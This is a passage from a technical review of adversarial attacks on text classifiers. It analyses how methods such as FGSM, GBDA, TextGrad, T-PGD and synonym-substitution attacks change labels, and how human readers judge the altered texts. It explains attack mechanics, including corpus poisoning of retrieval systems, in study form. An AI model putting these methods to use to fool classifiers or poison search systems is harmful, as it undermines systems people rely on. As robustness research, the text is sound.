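| FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.40$ | 12.13 → 13.34 | 1.46 → 64.95 | 11.28 → 58.80 |
| FGVM, $\epsilon = 15$ | 68.88 → 85.38 | 77.47 → 79.90 | 59.15 → 79.83 |
| FGVM, $\epsilon = 100$ | 59.25 → 79.64 | 63.49 → 65.23 | 40.00 → 51.11 |
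| DeepFool, factor 20 | 55.69 → 82.98 | 44.16 → 67.66 | 11.63 → 40.34 |
| DeepFool, factor 50 | 54.53 → 64.16 | 44.16 → 47.15 | 11.62 → 14.02 |

The 12.13% for film reviews is exactly $100 - 87.87$, and the 1.46% for two-topic newswires is exactly $100 - 98.54$. With two classes, this happens if the noise flips every prediction, including the wrong ones, which become correct. It also suggests that the attack moved each text away from the label the classifier had predicted. If it had moved each text away from its true label, texts the classifier already got wrong would have stayed wrong, and accuracy would have fallen to about zero.

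Rounding then undid many of the flips. On the film reviews, accuracy after rounding was 67.70% at $\epsilon = 0.25$, 40.74% at $\epsilon = 0.30$ and 19.90% at $\epsilon = 0.35$. If flips survived equally often on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and incorrectly, only about 27% of the reviews still had a flipped label after rounding at $\epsilon = 0.25$, compared with about 98% at $\epsilon = 0.40$, and most of that increase came by $\epsilon = 0.35$. On the two-topic newswires, only about 35% of the flips survived rounding even at the strongest noise.

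FGVM often failed for a different reason, before any rounding. Gong and colleagues note that most gradients are close to zero, so the method needs a much larger $\epsilon$. Saturation probably makes this worse. Texts that the classifier labels with high confidence would receive almost no noise, while less certain ones would receive enough to survive rounding. This would explain why rounding restored only about two percentage points on the two-topic newswires. The explanation assumes that FGVM used the raw gradient without first dividing it by its length. The paper is unclear on this because the relevant sentence breaks off halfway.

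Before rounding, accuracy under DeepFool stayed near 50% on both two-class tasks, which is also puzzling because its shifts are supposed to move every text across the boundary. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* offers a possible reason, which is that FGSM and DeepFool can flip labels mostly in one direction. An attack that pushed every text into the same class would leave accuracy at 50% on a balanced test set. DeepFool did not have this problem with five topics, where a factor of 50 lowered accuracy on actual text from 87.01% to 14.02%.

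### What the altered texts looked like

These accuracy figures are hard to interpret without knowing how much the texts changed. Gong and colleagues don't report the average number of changed words, the average Word Mover's Distance, or any ratings by human readers. They print nine examples, including three from DeepFool, which changed about 1% of the words. FGSM changed between 9% and 20% of the words in its examples.

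In one FGVM example, the only visible change to a film review is from "4/10" to "7/10" in its last line. The paper lists the label change as 1 to 0 without defining the classes, but the edit changes the reviewer's verdict either way. In the IMDB dataset, scores of 4 or less count as negative and scores of 7 or more as positive. A reader would therefore expect the label to depend on this number, so the text is not an adversarial example in the sense used here. Its Word Mover's Distance of 0.0089 is the lowest of the nine. The embeddings of numbers lie close together, so swapping one number for another adds little to the distance.

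The altered version of a newswire about vermin eating China's grain stocks has the same flaw. The attack changed "grain" to "gas" in one place and "carrying" in another, removing the word that named the topic.

Other replacements make little sense. DeepFool turned "cliché" into "TahitiNut", which appears to be a username in GloVe's huge vocabulary. FGSM changed "still gives you an eerie feeling" to "not gives you considered unnerving feeling". Gong and colleagues still describe their texts as very high in quality. They were partly right to expect embeddings to lead the attack to related words, since "unnerving" is a good substitute for "eerie", but the method doesn't require the new word to fit the sentence.

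### Withdrawal and re-tests

Gong and colleagues withdrew the paper after two days and did not say which crucial details it lacked. Two missing details that someone repeating the experiments would need are the exact form of the FGVM noise and the label used for the gradient.

Other researchers continued to use the first version, but descriptions of it differ. Gong and colleagues write that important words receive more noise. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* describes the method as treating all words as equally vulnerable and replacing all of them with their nearest neighbours. Treating words as equally vulnerable fits FGSM but not FGVM or DeepFool. The claim that all words are replaced is misleading, because for many words the nearest neighbour of the shifted vector is the original word.

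Li and colleagues ran the method as a baseline for their own attack, as did Lei and colleagues. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, made a more detailed comparison. They tuned each attack to reduce a classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, then measured how much the altered texts overlapped with the originals by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared words and word sequences. The results below are for an LSTM classifier that labelled 96.8% of short Yelp reviews correctly before the attacks.

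| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with rounding | 72.7% | 2.7 |
| FGVM with rounding | 77.8% | 4.6 |
| DeepFool with rounding | 72.1% | 3.1 |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 |

A BLEU score below 5 means almost nothing of the original review remains, and Xu and colleagues call such output "word salad". FGVM did better against a convolutional classifier, the design that Gong and colleagues had used, but only while the attack was weak. The BLEU score was 89.0 when FGVM lowered that classifier's accuracy from 94.3% to 93.4%, but 20.6 when it lowered accuracy to 82.6%.

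TYC, an attack by Tsai and colleagues (2019), also shifts the embeddings and rounds them to the nearest words, but it treats the results only as candidates and swaps them into the text one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable words. TYC preserved far more of the text than the original method did, so much of the original method's damage probably comes from changing every word whose embedding has crossed a midpoint.

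Rounding causes the same trouble with recent language models. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimised an adversarial embedding and then replaced it with the nearest tokens in the vocabulary. The attack loss typically returned to its level before the optimisation. The nearest tokens were often farther from the embedding than the attack could tolerate.

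### Optimising probabilities instead of vectors

One remedy is to keep the optimisation close to real words from the start. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA, an attack that does this by optimising a probability for every possible token at every position.

For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, GBDA stores a table $\Theta$ with $n \times V$ numbers. The softmax function turns row $i$ into probabilities $\pi_{i1}, \dots, \pi_{iV}$. The classifier then receives the weighted average of all the token embeddings,

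$$\bar e_i = \sum_{j} \pi_{ij}\, e_j .$$

If "good" has a probability of 0.7 and "great" 0.3, the average lies three-tenths of the way from one to the other. The attacker can differentiate the loss with respect to the table and adjust it in small steps. For a plain softmax, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \Theta_{ij}} = \pi_{ij}\; g_i \cdot (e_j - \bar e_i) .$$

At the start, the original token has nearly all the probability, so $\bar e_i$ is close to that token's embedding and the product is almost exactly HotFlip's predicted gain, weighted by $\pi_{ij}$. GBDA therefore starts with the same information as HotFlip, but it takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, whereas HotFlip uses a single estimate for a whole swap.

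An average of two word embeddings usually isn't the embedding of any word, so Guo and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax to keep the averages close to single tokens. It adds random noise to the entries of $\Theta$, divides the results by a temperature, and then applies the softmax. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight in each sample goes to one token.

The quantity they minimise has three parts:

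$$\max\!\big(z_y - \max_{k \neq y} z_k + \kappa,\ 0\big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL} \;+\; \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}) .$$

The first term reaches zero once the logit of some wrong class exceeds that of the correct class $y$ by a margin $\kappa$. NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, which is high for text that reads badly. $R_{\text{BERT}}$ is BERTScore, which measures similarity by comparing the embeddings of words in context. Gong and colleagues' method has no counterpart to the last two terms.

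After 100 optimisation steps, GBDA draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one that fools the classifier. It needs repeated draws because fooling the classifier with averaged embeddings doesn't guarantee that a text made of real tokens will fool it too.

The attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5%, and on film reviews from 93.0% to 3.0%. The probabilities also transferred to other models. When Guo and colleagues optimised them on GPT-2 and tested samples on a BERT classifier of film reviews, using only its labels, the classifier's accuracy fell to 8.5% after an average of 116 queries. BERT-Attack, a black-box method that also needs confidence scores, lowered accuracy to 11.4% with 454 queries.

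Some of GBDA's successes resemble the change from "4/10" to "7/10". In one example, the classifier decides whether a first sentence supports or contradicts a second. The first sentence refers to official limits for pesticides in water. The second originally stated that there was "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration, and GBDA changed "no" to "varying". The classifier's label changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably correct for the new sentence. The similarity term penalizes such edits but does not rule them out.

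*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses averaged embeddings to measure sensitivity rather than to generate texts. It gives each original token of a financial text a logit of 20 and every other token 0, so the original has a probability of about 0.99994. It then computes how the models' outputs respond to small changes in the logits. GBDA starts from a logit of 12 or 15, which would give the original a probability of about 0.84 or 0.99 with the same vocabulary, so other tokens get more of the probability.

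### Choosing the position and the word together

For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522, GBDA's table has about 6.1 million entries, although the attack usually needs to change only a few tokens. *TextGrad* narrows the search by first using a masked language model, which predicts a word from its context, to produce a short list of candidates at each position.

The attack then optimises two sets of numbers between 0 and 1. The site variable $z_i$ is the probability of changing position $i$, and $u_{ij}$ is the probability of using candidate $j$ if that position is changed. The site variables must sum to at most $k$, the permitted number of changes. With 50 candidates per position, a 200-token text needs 10,200 variables.

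In each step, the attack samples 20 sets of choices from these probabilities and averages the gradients of the loss over the resulting texts. The classifier therefore processes real tokens throughout the optimisation, whereas Gong and colleagues' method produces them only at the end. The attack then updates the probabilities and moves them to the nearest values that satisfy the limits. This is projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on images. A penalty discourages replacements to which the language model assigns low probability.

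The site variables serve as a word-importance ranking. If the attack mixes embeddings, so that position $i$ has the vector $(1 - z_i)\,e_a + z_i\,e_b$ for an original token $a$ and a sampled candidate $b$, then the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$ is the predicted gain $g_i \cdot (e_b - e_a)$. A position scores well only if it has a useful replacement, which avoids the mistake of ranking by gradient norm, shown in the worked example above.

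The experiments compared *TextGrad* with a greedy search that ranked the words by importance and used the same candidates. On short film reviews with a BERT classifier, *TextGrad* succeeded on 93.51% of the texts, the greedy search on 87.79% and HotFlip on 56.07%. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, *TextGrad* succeeded on 71.91% and the greedy search on 60.67%. Since the candidates were the same, *TextGrad*'s gain over the greedy search comes mainly from its search method. When each attack could change only 5% of the words, *TextGrad* succeeded on 31.56% of the film reviews, compared with 20.11% for the best of the other methods tested.

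In the same experiments, GBDA's success rate was 85.70% on film reviews and 70.28% on news topics. GBDA was much more successful on news topics in Guo and colleagues' test, where accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%, a success rate of about 97%. The two tests used different limits. Most attacks in the *TextGrad* comparison could change at most a quarter of the words, while GBDA as published has no fixed limit. *TextGrad* took 3.65 seconds per text, compared with 11.44 for GBDA and 1.03 for TextFooler's greedy search.

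### Decoding with a language model

Another remedy still adds noise to the embeddings but replaces the rounding step. In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pass the shifted embeddings through several layers of a BERT model, then turn the results back into words with its masked-language-model head, the output layer that BERT uses in training to fill in missing words. Unlike nearest-word rounding, which treats each position separately, the head works on vectors that already reflect the surrounding words.

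Their attack, T-PGD, first masks one random word and adds a little random noise. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Decode the shifted embeddings into a text.
2. If the text is new and closer to the original than earlier attempts, submit it to the target classifier.
3. If the attack has not succeeded, move the noise a small distance along the gradient and decode again.

After a failed attempt, T-PGD continues from the shifted embeddings, not from those of the decoded words. Steps too small to change the text can therefore add up until the decoder chooses another word. Rounding after every step would erase this progress. A second loss term rewards shifts from which the decoder can still recover the original text.

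The attack computes gradients on the attacker's own BERT classifier and uses only labels from the target, so it is white-box for the attacker's model but black-box for the target. It succeeded on 97.00% of short film reviews against a BERT target and 94.75% against RoBERTa, a related model. In the same label-only setting, GBDA reached 57.19% and 58.05%, respectively.

Yuan and colleagues also tested how much the gradient contributed by replacing the gradient-based noise with random noise of the same mean and variance. The success rate against BERT fell from 97.00% to 47.48%, so random noise followed by decoding was still enough to fool the classifier on almost half the texts. Dropping the loss term for recovering the original raised the success rate to 100% but lowered the similarity score from 0.92 to 0.79.

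Human readers were less convinced that the texts kept their meaning. Three judges assigned the correct sentiment to 92% of the original reviews, but only 68% of those altered by T-PGD and 48% of those altered by BERT-Attack. Many of the attacks automatically counted as successes would therefore not qualify as adversarial examples.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) includes T-PGD in a test of detectors for machine-generated text and describes it as a black-box attack that needs no queries. In the original T-PGD experiments, however, it averaged about 211 queries per text against the transformer XLNet, compared with 67 for BERT-Attack.

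Later work has also trained decoders to turn vectors back into text. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) attacks search systems that find documents by comparing embeddings. It trains a model to recover a document's tokens from the search system's vectors for them, then perturbs those vectors and decodes the result. *SPARTA* (2025) searches the internal space of a text autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a vector and reconstructs it. This produces whole paraphrases, while GBDA can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. SPARTA's target is a model that marks the part of an image described by a text, and the search needs no gradients from that model.

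In *TROPT*, a software library for attacks of this kind, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) describe three current strategies for searching over text: optimisation in the embedding space, HotFlip-style swaps guided by gradients, and methods that use no gradients. Optimising embeddings can require a lot of tuning. When *SPARTA* used GBDA as a white-box baseline, searching for suitable settings took about 31 hours on 24 data-centre GPUs.

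## Deleting, inserting and replacing words under linguistic rules

Two attacks from 2017 avoided the rounding problem by working with real words from the start. They used the gradient to find the influential words in a text, then edited the text under rules of thumb about English, for example that removing an adverb usually leaves a sentence intact. Liang and colleagues did much of this by hand, and Samanta and Mehta automated it.

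### Hot phrases and hand-made edits

Liang and colleagues mainly attacked a character-level convolutional network that sorts short encyclopaedic descriptions into 14 classes, such as Company, Building and Film. For every training text, they computed the gradient of the loss at each character and marked the 50 characters with the largest values. A word with at least three marked characters counts as hot, and neighbouring hot words form a hot phrase.

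To make the classifier choose a particular class, the attacker inserts the hot phrases that recur most often in that class. For Building, the most frequent was "historic", with 7,279 occurrences. The attacker uses the hot phrases in the text under attack to decide where to edit. The table gives one example of each kind of edit, with the classifier's confidence.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
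| Insert "historic" into a description of Uganda's stock exchange | Company, 99.7% | Building, 88.6% |
| Add an invented fact, that a light aircraft appeared in a romantic film | Means of Transportation, 99.9% | Film, 90.2% |
| Misspell "film" as "flim" | Film, 99.6% | Company, 99.0% |
| Remove "British" from "seven-part British television series" | Film, 95.5% | Film, 60.5% |

Removal alone often failed to change the label because Liang and colleagues removed only inessential words, so they combined it with other edits. In one example, the classifier labelled a text about roads in Boston as Building with 83.7% confidence. One removal, one invented fact and one altered character, applied separately, lowered that confidence by 27.3, 17.5 and 10.1 points without changing the label. Applied together, they changed the label to Means of Transportation with 95.7% confidence.

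They also attacked a word-level review classifier. One positive review called *Spider-Man* better than any blockbuster "we had to endure last summer". Inserting "boring" before "summer" changed the label from positive (97.8%) to negative (90.2%). The review is just as favourable to a reader, because the new word describes the previous year's films.

Twenty-three students each read ten original and ten altered texts, and they classified 94.2% of the originals and 94.8% of the altered texts correctly. When asked to point out edits, they marked 240 places, only 12 of which matched any of the 594 real changes.

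Few automatic attacks have done as well with human readers, but the comparison makes the method look better than it is. Each altered text took about 15 minutes to write. The paper lists 26 successful attacks on the 14-class task but gives no success rate over a full test set. Topic labels are also hard to change, since a text about an aircraft is still about an aircraft after it mentions that the aircraft appeared in a film. The invented fact preserves the label but makes the text false, and Liang and colleagues chose inventions that a web search could not disprove.

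The gradient was useful but not essential. Blanking out one word at a time and observing the classifier's confidence instead identified about 80% of the same phrases to insert, in roughly the same computing time.

### Samanta and Mehta's algorithm

Samanta and Mehta replaced the human editor with an automated loop. In the steps below, $C(w)$ is their gradient score from earlier, which estimates how much the word $w$ contributes to the current label.

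1. Rank the words of the text by $C(w)$, highest first.
2. Take the next word in the ranking. If it is an adverb with a high score, delete it.
3. Otherwise, find the candidate $p$ with the lowest score $C(p)$. If $p$ is an adverb and the word is an adjective, insert $p$ in front of the word.
4. If neither rule applies, replace the word with $p$. A candidate from the list of genre keywords, described below, must have the same part of speech as the word it replaces. If it doesn't, take the next-best candidate.
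5. Run the classifier on the new text. Stop if the label has changed, and return to step 2 if it has not.

Because the classifier takes word counts instead of embeddings, its input has a count for every word in the vocabulary, including words absent from the text. The backward pass that ranks the words in the text can therefore also score candidate words to insert or use as replacements. The linear estimate then gives the effect of each edit.

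| Edit | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Delete $w$ | $C(w)$ |
| Insert $p$ | $-C(p)$ |
| Replace $w$ with $p$ | $C(w) - C(p)$ |

The last row is HotFlip's estimate for a swap, written with counts instead of one-hot vectors. For a given word, the candidate with the lowest score has the largest predicted gain. The attack orders the words less well, because it uses $C(w)$ alone. Suppose "superb" has a score of 0.8 and its best candidate 0.7, while "fun" has a score of 0.5 and its best candidate $-0.4$. The attack changes "superb" first, for a predicted gain of 0.1, although the predicted gain for "fun" is 0.9. The published algorithm also doesn't check that a candidate scores lower than the word it replaces, so some replacements may strengthen the current label.

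The insertion rule also leaves the influential adjective in place, so the predicted gain is smaller by $C(w)$ than if the attack had replaced the adjective with the same candidate.

Counts also discard word order, so "wonderful cast, dreadful plot" and "dreadful cast, wonderful plot" are the same input to this classifier. An inserted adverb has the same effect on the output wherever it goes, and placing it before an adjective only makes the sentence readable.

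### Synonyms, typos and genre keywords

The candidates for each word come from up to three sources. These include synonyms, such as "nice" or "decent" for "good", and typing errors that are also real words, such as "god" or "goods" for "good", which a spelling checker will not flag.

The third source is genre keywords, words whose connotation depends on the kind of film. Samanta and Mehta's example is "hilarious", which is praise for a comedy but an insult to a horror film. A classifier that ignores genre learns only that the word usually appears in positive reviews. An attacker can therefore add it to a negative review of a horror film, where it reads as another complaint but pushes the classifier towards a positive label.

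To find such words automatically, they compare how often each word occurs in the two classes. Let $\delta_j$ be the set of words typical of class $j$ across all reviews, and $\delta_{i,k}$ the set typical of class $i$ within genre $k$. For a review in genre $k$ with the label $i$, the attack adds

$$\delta_j \cap \delta_{i,k}, \qquad j \neq i ,$$

to the candidates. These words are typical of the opposite class in general but of the review's own class within its genre.

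The method assumes that a difference in frequency reflects a difference in meaning. But a word may be common in negative reviews of dramas because a few bad films received many reviews, and a reader would then not see the word as a criticism. The experiments covered action films, comedies and dramas, so they did not test the horror example.

### Results on reviews and tweets

Samanta and Mehta attacked convolutional classifiers that predicted the sentiment of IMDB film reviews and the gender of Twitter users. All figures in the table are percentages except the similarity scores, which come from the spaCy software library and cover only the texts whose label the attack changed.

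| | Reviews, with genre keywords | Reviews, without genre keywords | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 74.53 | 74.53 | 63.43 |
| Accuracy under attack | 32.55 | 57.31 | 50.10 |
| Texts whose label changed | 90.64 | 42.76 | 58.53 |
| Average similarity to the original | 0.9164 | 0.9732 | 0.972 |

Using genre keywords more than doubled the share of reviews the attack could flip. It also lowered the average similarity, but the averages with and without keywords cover different sets of reviews. The average without keywords leaves out most reviews, including any that the attack could have flipped only with larger changes.

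The accuracy figures understate the attack. The algorithm runs until the predicted label changes, whether or not that label was correct, so it also corrects some of the classifier's mistakes, as Gong and colleagues' noise did. Let $a$ be the share of all reviews that went from right to wrong and $b$ the share that went from wrong to right. With genre keywords,

$$a + b = 90.64, \qquad a - b = 74.53 - 32.55 = 41.98 ,$$

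which gives $a = 66.31$ and $b = 24.33$. The attack thus corrected nearly all of the 25.47% of reviews that the classifier had got wrong. If Samanta and Mehta had left those alone, as most later studies do, accuracy under attack would have been $74.53 - 66.31 = 8.22\%$. The same calculation gives 44.54% for reviews without genre keywords and 27.50% for tweets.

The classifiers were weak even before the attack, and stronger ones might have been harder to fool. Accuracy on IMDB reviews was 74.53%, compared with 87.87% for Gong and colleagues' convolutional network.

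The paper's only comparison is with TextFool (unrelated to the later TextFooler), which changed the labels of 0.64% of the reviews and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. TextFool is Samanta and Mehta's reconstruction of the method of Liang and colleagues, and they warn that it may not be exact because Liang and colleagues did not fully explain their heuristics. A program that uses synonyms and typing errors is also a poor substitute for a person who spends 15 minutes inventing a plausible fact, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

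On the tweets, TextFool lowered accuracy from 63.43% to 63.23%. The paper gives TextFool's "ratio of perturbed samples" as 0.03, which makes sense as a fraction (3%) but not as a percentage, since changing 0.03% of the labels could not lower accuracy by 0.20 points.

### The rules applied to real sentences

Samanta and Mehta report no ratings by human readers, but they print three altered texts that show how the rules worked in practice.

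In a positive review of a vampire film, the attack changed "a real winner" to "a real whiner". The change satisfies the rule for typing errors because "whiner" is an English word, and it would also have passed a part-of-speech check because both words are nouns. The phrase now reads as an insult, but the review still ends by recommending the film to vampire lovers, so most readers would probably call it positive.

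The attack also deleted "interesting" from the same review, leaving "made for an 2 hours". The algorithm may delete only adverbs, but "interesting" is an adjective. Either the software mislabelled the word or the program did not follow the published rules.

In a negative review, "plotless comedy" became "plotless funny", with an adjective where the sentence needs a noun. The attack requires matching parts of speech only for genre keywords, so its rules allow this change if "funny" came from the list of synonyms. The attack also changed "few and far between" to "little and far between" and inserted "greatly" before "meaningful". In a tweet, "charger broke" became "charger damage". Three of the seven edits in the three texts leave a plainly ungrammatical sentence.

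A worse flaw of the adverb rule is that it can reverse a sentence's meaning. Samanta and Mehta reason that adverbs add emphasis, but "never" and "hardly" are also adverbs. In the original negative review, the reviewer complains that the stories "are never elevated into a meaningful whole". TextFool deleted "never", which reversed the complaint, and Samanta and Mehta's rule would allow the same deletion if the word's score were high enough.

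Matching parts of speech more strictly would have prevented "plotless funny", but it doesn't ensure that a replacement keeps the meaning. *Breaking BERT* (2025), which describes a gradient attack on a tweet classifier, gives the example of replacing "expensive" with "cheap". Both are adjectives, but the change reverses the sentiment.

Few readers could guess a user's gender from a tweet such as "charger broke and phone died". If readers have no firm opinion about the original text, the altered text cannot preserve that opinion. The 58.53% success rate on tweets therefore measures only how easily the alterations change the classifier's output.

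### Success under stricter constraints

Later attacks added measures of similarity to the rules about parts of speech. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested how well two of these attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, worked. TextFooler replaces words with neighbours in an embedding space designed to separate antonyms, and compares the whole altered sentence with the original. GeneticAttack uses the same kind of neighbours but searches with a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates many altered texts at once.

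People rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one case, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Judges shown a mixture of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

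Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter limits. They raised the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the old and new sentences, and rejected any change that introduced an error detected by LanguageTool. They kept the same search method. The table shows the results against BERT classifiers.

| | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews | Short film reviews |
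|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, strict limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Meaning rating, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, strict limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |

In one negative review, the attack stayed within the strict limits by changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", and BERT relabelled the review as positive. Such edits are close to the ideal of a change that no reader would care about, but the attack found them for only a small minority of texts.

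They removed one limit at a time to see which mattered most. Without the grammar checker, the success rate on IMDB reviews rose only from 13.9% to 15.0%. Without the sentence limit it rose to 45.0%, and without the word limit to 87.1%. The attack therefore depends heavily on replacements that are not close synonyms. With the strict limits in place, a better search helped little. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of the short reviews, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's greedy search, and needed about 160 times as many queries.

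Morris and colleagues set their limits so that readers would agree that the *meaning* had survived, while the definition used here requires only that readers would still assign the same *label*. A review that loses a detail about its director can still be clearly negative, so these results don't show that most of TextFooler's successes were invalid as adversarial examples. To estimate how many attacks meet the weaker requirement, a study would need people to label the altered texts.

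### Whether readers keep the label

Xu and colleagues had crowd workers rate the output of three attacks on a classifier of Yelp reviews. Word overlap was a poor guide to meaning, since HotFlip's output scored high on BLEU but the workers rated it as poor paraphrase. The output of all three attacks conveyed the true sentiment less well than the original texts did, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the methods in a way "cheat" by reversing what the reviewer meant.

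*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger study covering nine attacks, surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of at most 50 words. Participants correctly labeled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The paper's headline figure is the 28.14% of altered texts that readers would misclassify, but participants also misclassified 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of that figure.

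The average hides large differences between attacks.

| Attack | Correct label from readers | Suspected as computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 88.78% | 21.43% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |

BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE take their candidate words from a masked language model, which can produce an antonym as easily as a synonym. Readers chose the correct label for texts altered by BAE and CLARE only slightly more often than chance. With TextFooler, which uses synonyms, the difference between readers' accuracy on the altered and original texts was not statistically significant.

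TextFooler therefore usually meets the weaker requirement, at least for short reviews, but its texts often fail the stricter one. Readers gave it only 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4 for preserving meaning, and most noticed that something was wrong.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that the share of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the correct label. More changes made a text less clear and more suspicious, but a single badly chosen word was enough to reverse the meaning of a short review. This limits how much a good importance ranking can help, because ranking only reduces the number of edits, and whether each edit is safe depends on the candidate set.

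They also warn against relying on grammar checkers. LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, but people reported that the attack had introduced errors in 40.6%. So the texts that Morris and colleagues filtered with the same checker may contain errors it missed.

The survey covered only attacks that replace words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that can also delete them. It replaces words with a language model's suggestions or removes them, and it changed the classifier's label for nearly every text. In a 2024 shared task, human judges assessed a sample of its output, all from a fact-checking dataset. They found that 7% of the texts kept their original meaning, 63% had changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. In one text, "Rage Against the Machine stopped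 being together" had become "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

Fazla and colleagues suspect that word removal caused much of the nonsense. They did not test the attack without it, and the sample came mostly from attacks on an adversarially trained classifier, which takes more drastic edits to fool. Small edits are also more likely to change the correct label in fact-checking than in sentiment analysis, because changing one name or date can make a true claim false.

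Automatic measures had given the same attack a semantic similarity of 0.84 on this task. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a similar gap for another entry in the competition, where judges found that only 11% of the texts kept their meaning. It suggests that one cause is that the similarity measure scores each sentence separately and averages the results. Reversing the meaning of one sentence in a long, otherwise unchanged text therefore barely lowers the average. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) also concludes that two other common similarity measures do not reflect the quality of adversarial texts. Samanta and Mehta's similarity of 0.9164 is thus weak evidence that their reviews kept their meaning.

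More recent attacks have not solved the problem. *LBA* (2026) introduces an attack that has access only to the classifier's labels and, like Samanta and Mehta's, filters candidates by part of speech. Ten volunteers labelled texts from this attack and four others. Depending on the attack, they correctly labelled 62.8% to 70.4% of short film reviews and 64.4% to 90.6% of full-length reviews. The new attack had the highest percentage in both cases.

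The paper doesn't report how well the volunteers did on the unaltered reviews, but it does report this for the language model GPT-4o. The new attack reduced the model's accuracy from 91.5% to 66.20% on short reviews, but only from 93.3% to 91.88% on full-length ones. Length probably explains much of the difference. The attack changed about 12% of the words in the short reviews and 4% in the long ones, and a long review contains many other clues to its author's opinion. Even so, the attack replaced "notch" with "buttocks" in one of the examples that the paper presents as high quality.

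Edits are also harder to notice in long texts. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. People with experience of academic writing had trouble finding the paragraph with substituted synonyms, even after learning that someone had altered the paper. This supports the claim that synonym attacks can go unnoticed, but a reader who misses a change may still be misinformed by it. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), for example, an attack on a news classifier replaces "Congress" with "Senate". The paper calls the change subtle, and the topic stays the same, but the news story now names the wrong legislative body.

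Much of this damage comes from editing one word at a time, since each replacement has to fit a sentence written around a different word. An attacker who rewrites a longer passage has more freedom to preserve its meaning. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) compared texts rephrased by a language model with those from earlier attacks. Annotators judged that the rephrased version preserved meaning better in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. Its advantage in sounding natural was smaller and disappeared for fact-checking.

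## Paraphrasing sentences first and then substituting words

The attack by Lei and colleagues paraphrases whole sentences first and replaces single words only if the paraphrases have not raised the target class's probability far enough. It uses the gradient only in the word stage, to choose which words to replace.

The sentence stage had a precedent in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), in which Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues trained a network to paraphrase a sentence in a chosen grammatical form and used its output as adversarial examples. The word stage builds on a greedy attack from the same year, which is also the main baseline in the experiments.

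### Greedy search by output alone

The older attack, from *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues, 2018), needs no gradient. It looks up the 15 nearest words to each word in the text, using an embedding space adjusted to bring synonyms together. It runs the classifier on the text with each possible replacement and keeps the single one that most raises the probability of the wrong class. It repeats this until that probability reaches 0.7 or half the words have changed.

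Each altered text $x'$ has to stay within two limits:

$$\lVert \bar v - \bar v' \rVert_2 < 0.2, \qquad \lvert \ln P(x) - \ln P(x') \rvert < 2 .$$

Here $\bar v$ and $\bar v'$ are the average word embeddings of the old and new texts, and $P$ is the probability that a small language model gives to a text. The first limit is meant to protect the meaning and the second the grammar. Kuleshov and colleagues dropped the second limit for spam because many of the messages were already malformed.

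The limit on the average is loose for long texts. In a text of 200 words, a replacement that lies 1 unit from the original word moves the average by only 0.005. The attack could make 39 such changes and stay within the limit, even if they all moved the average in the same direction.

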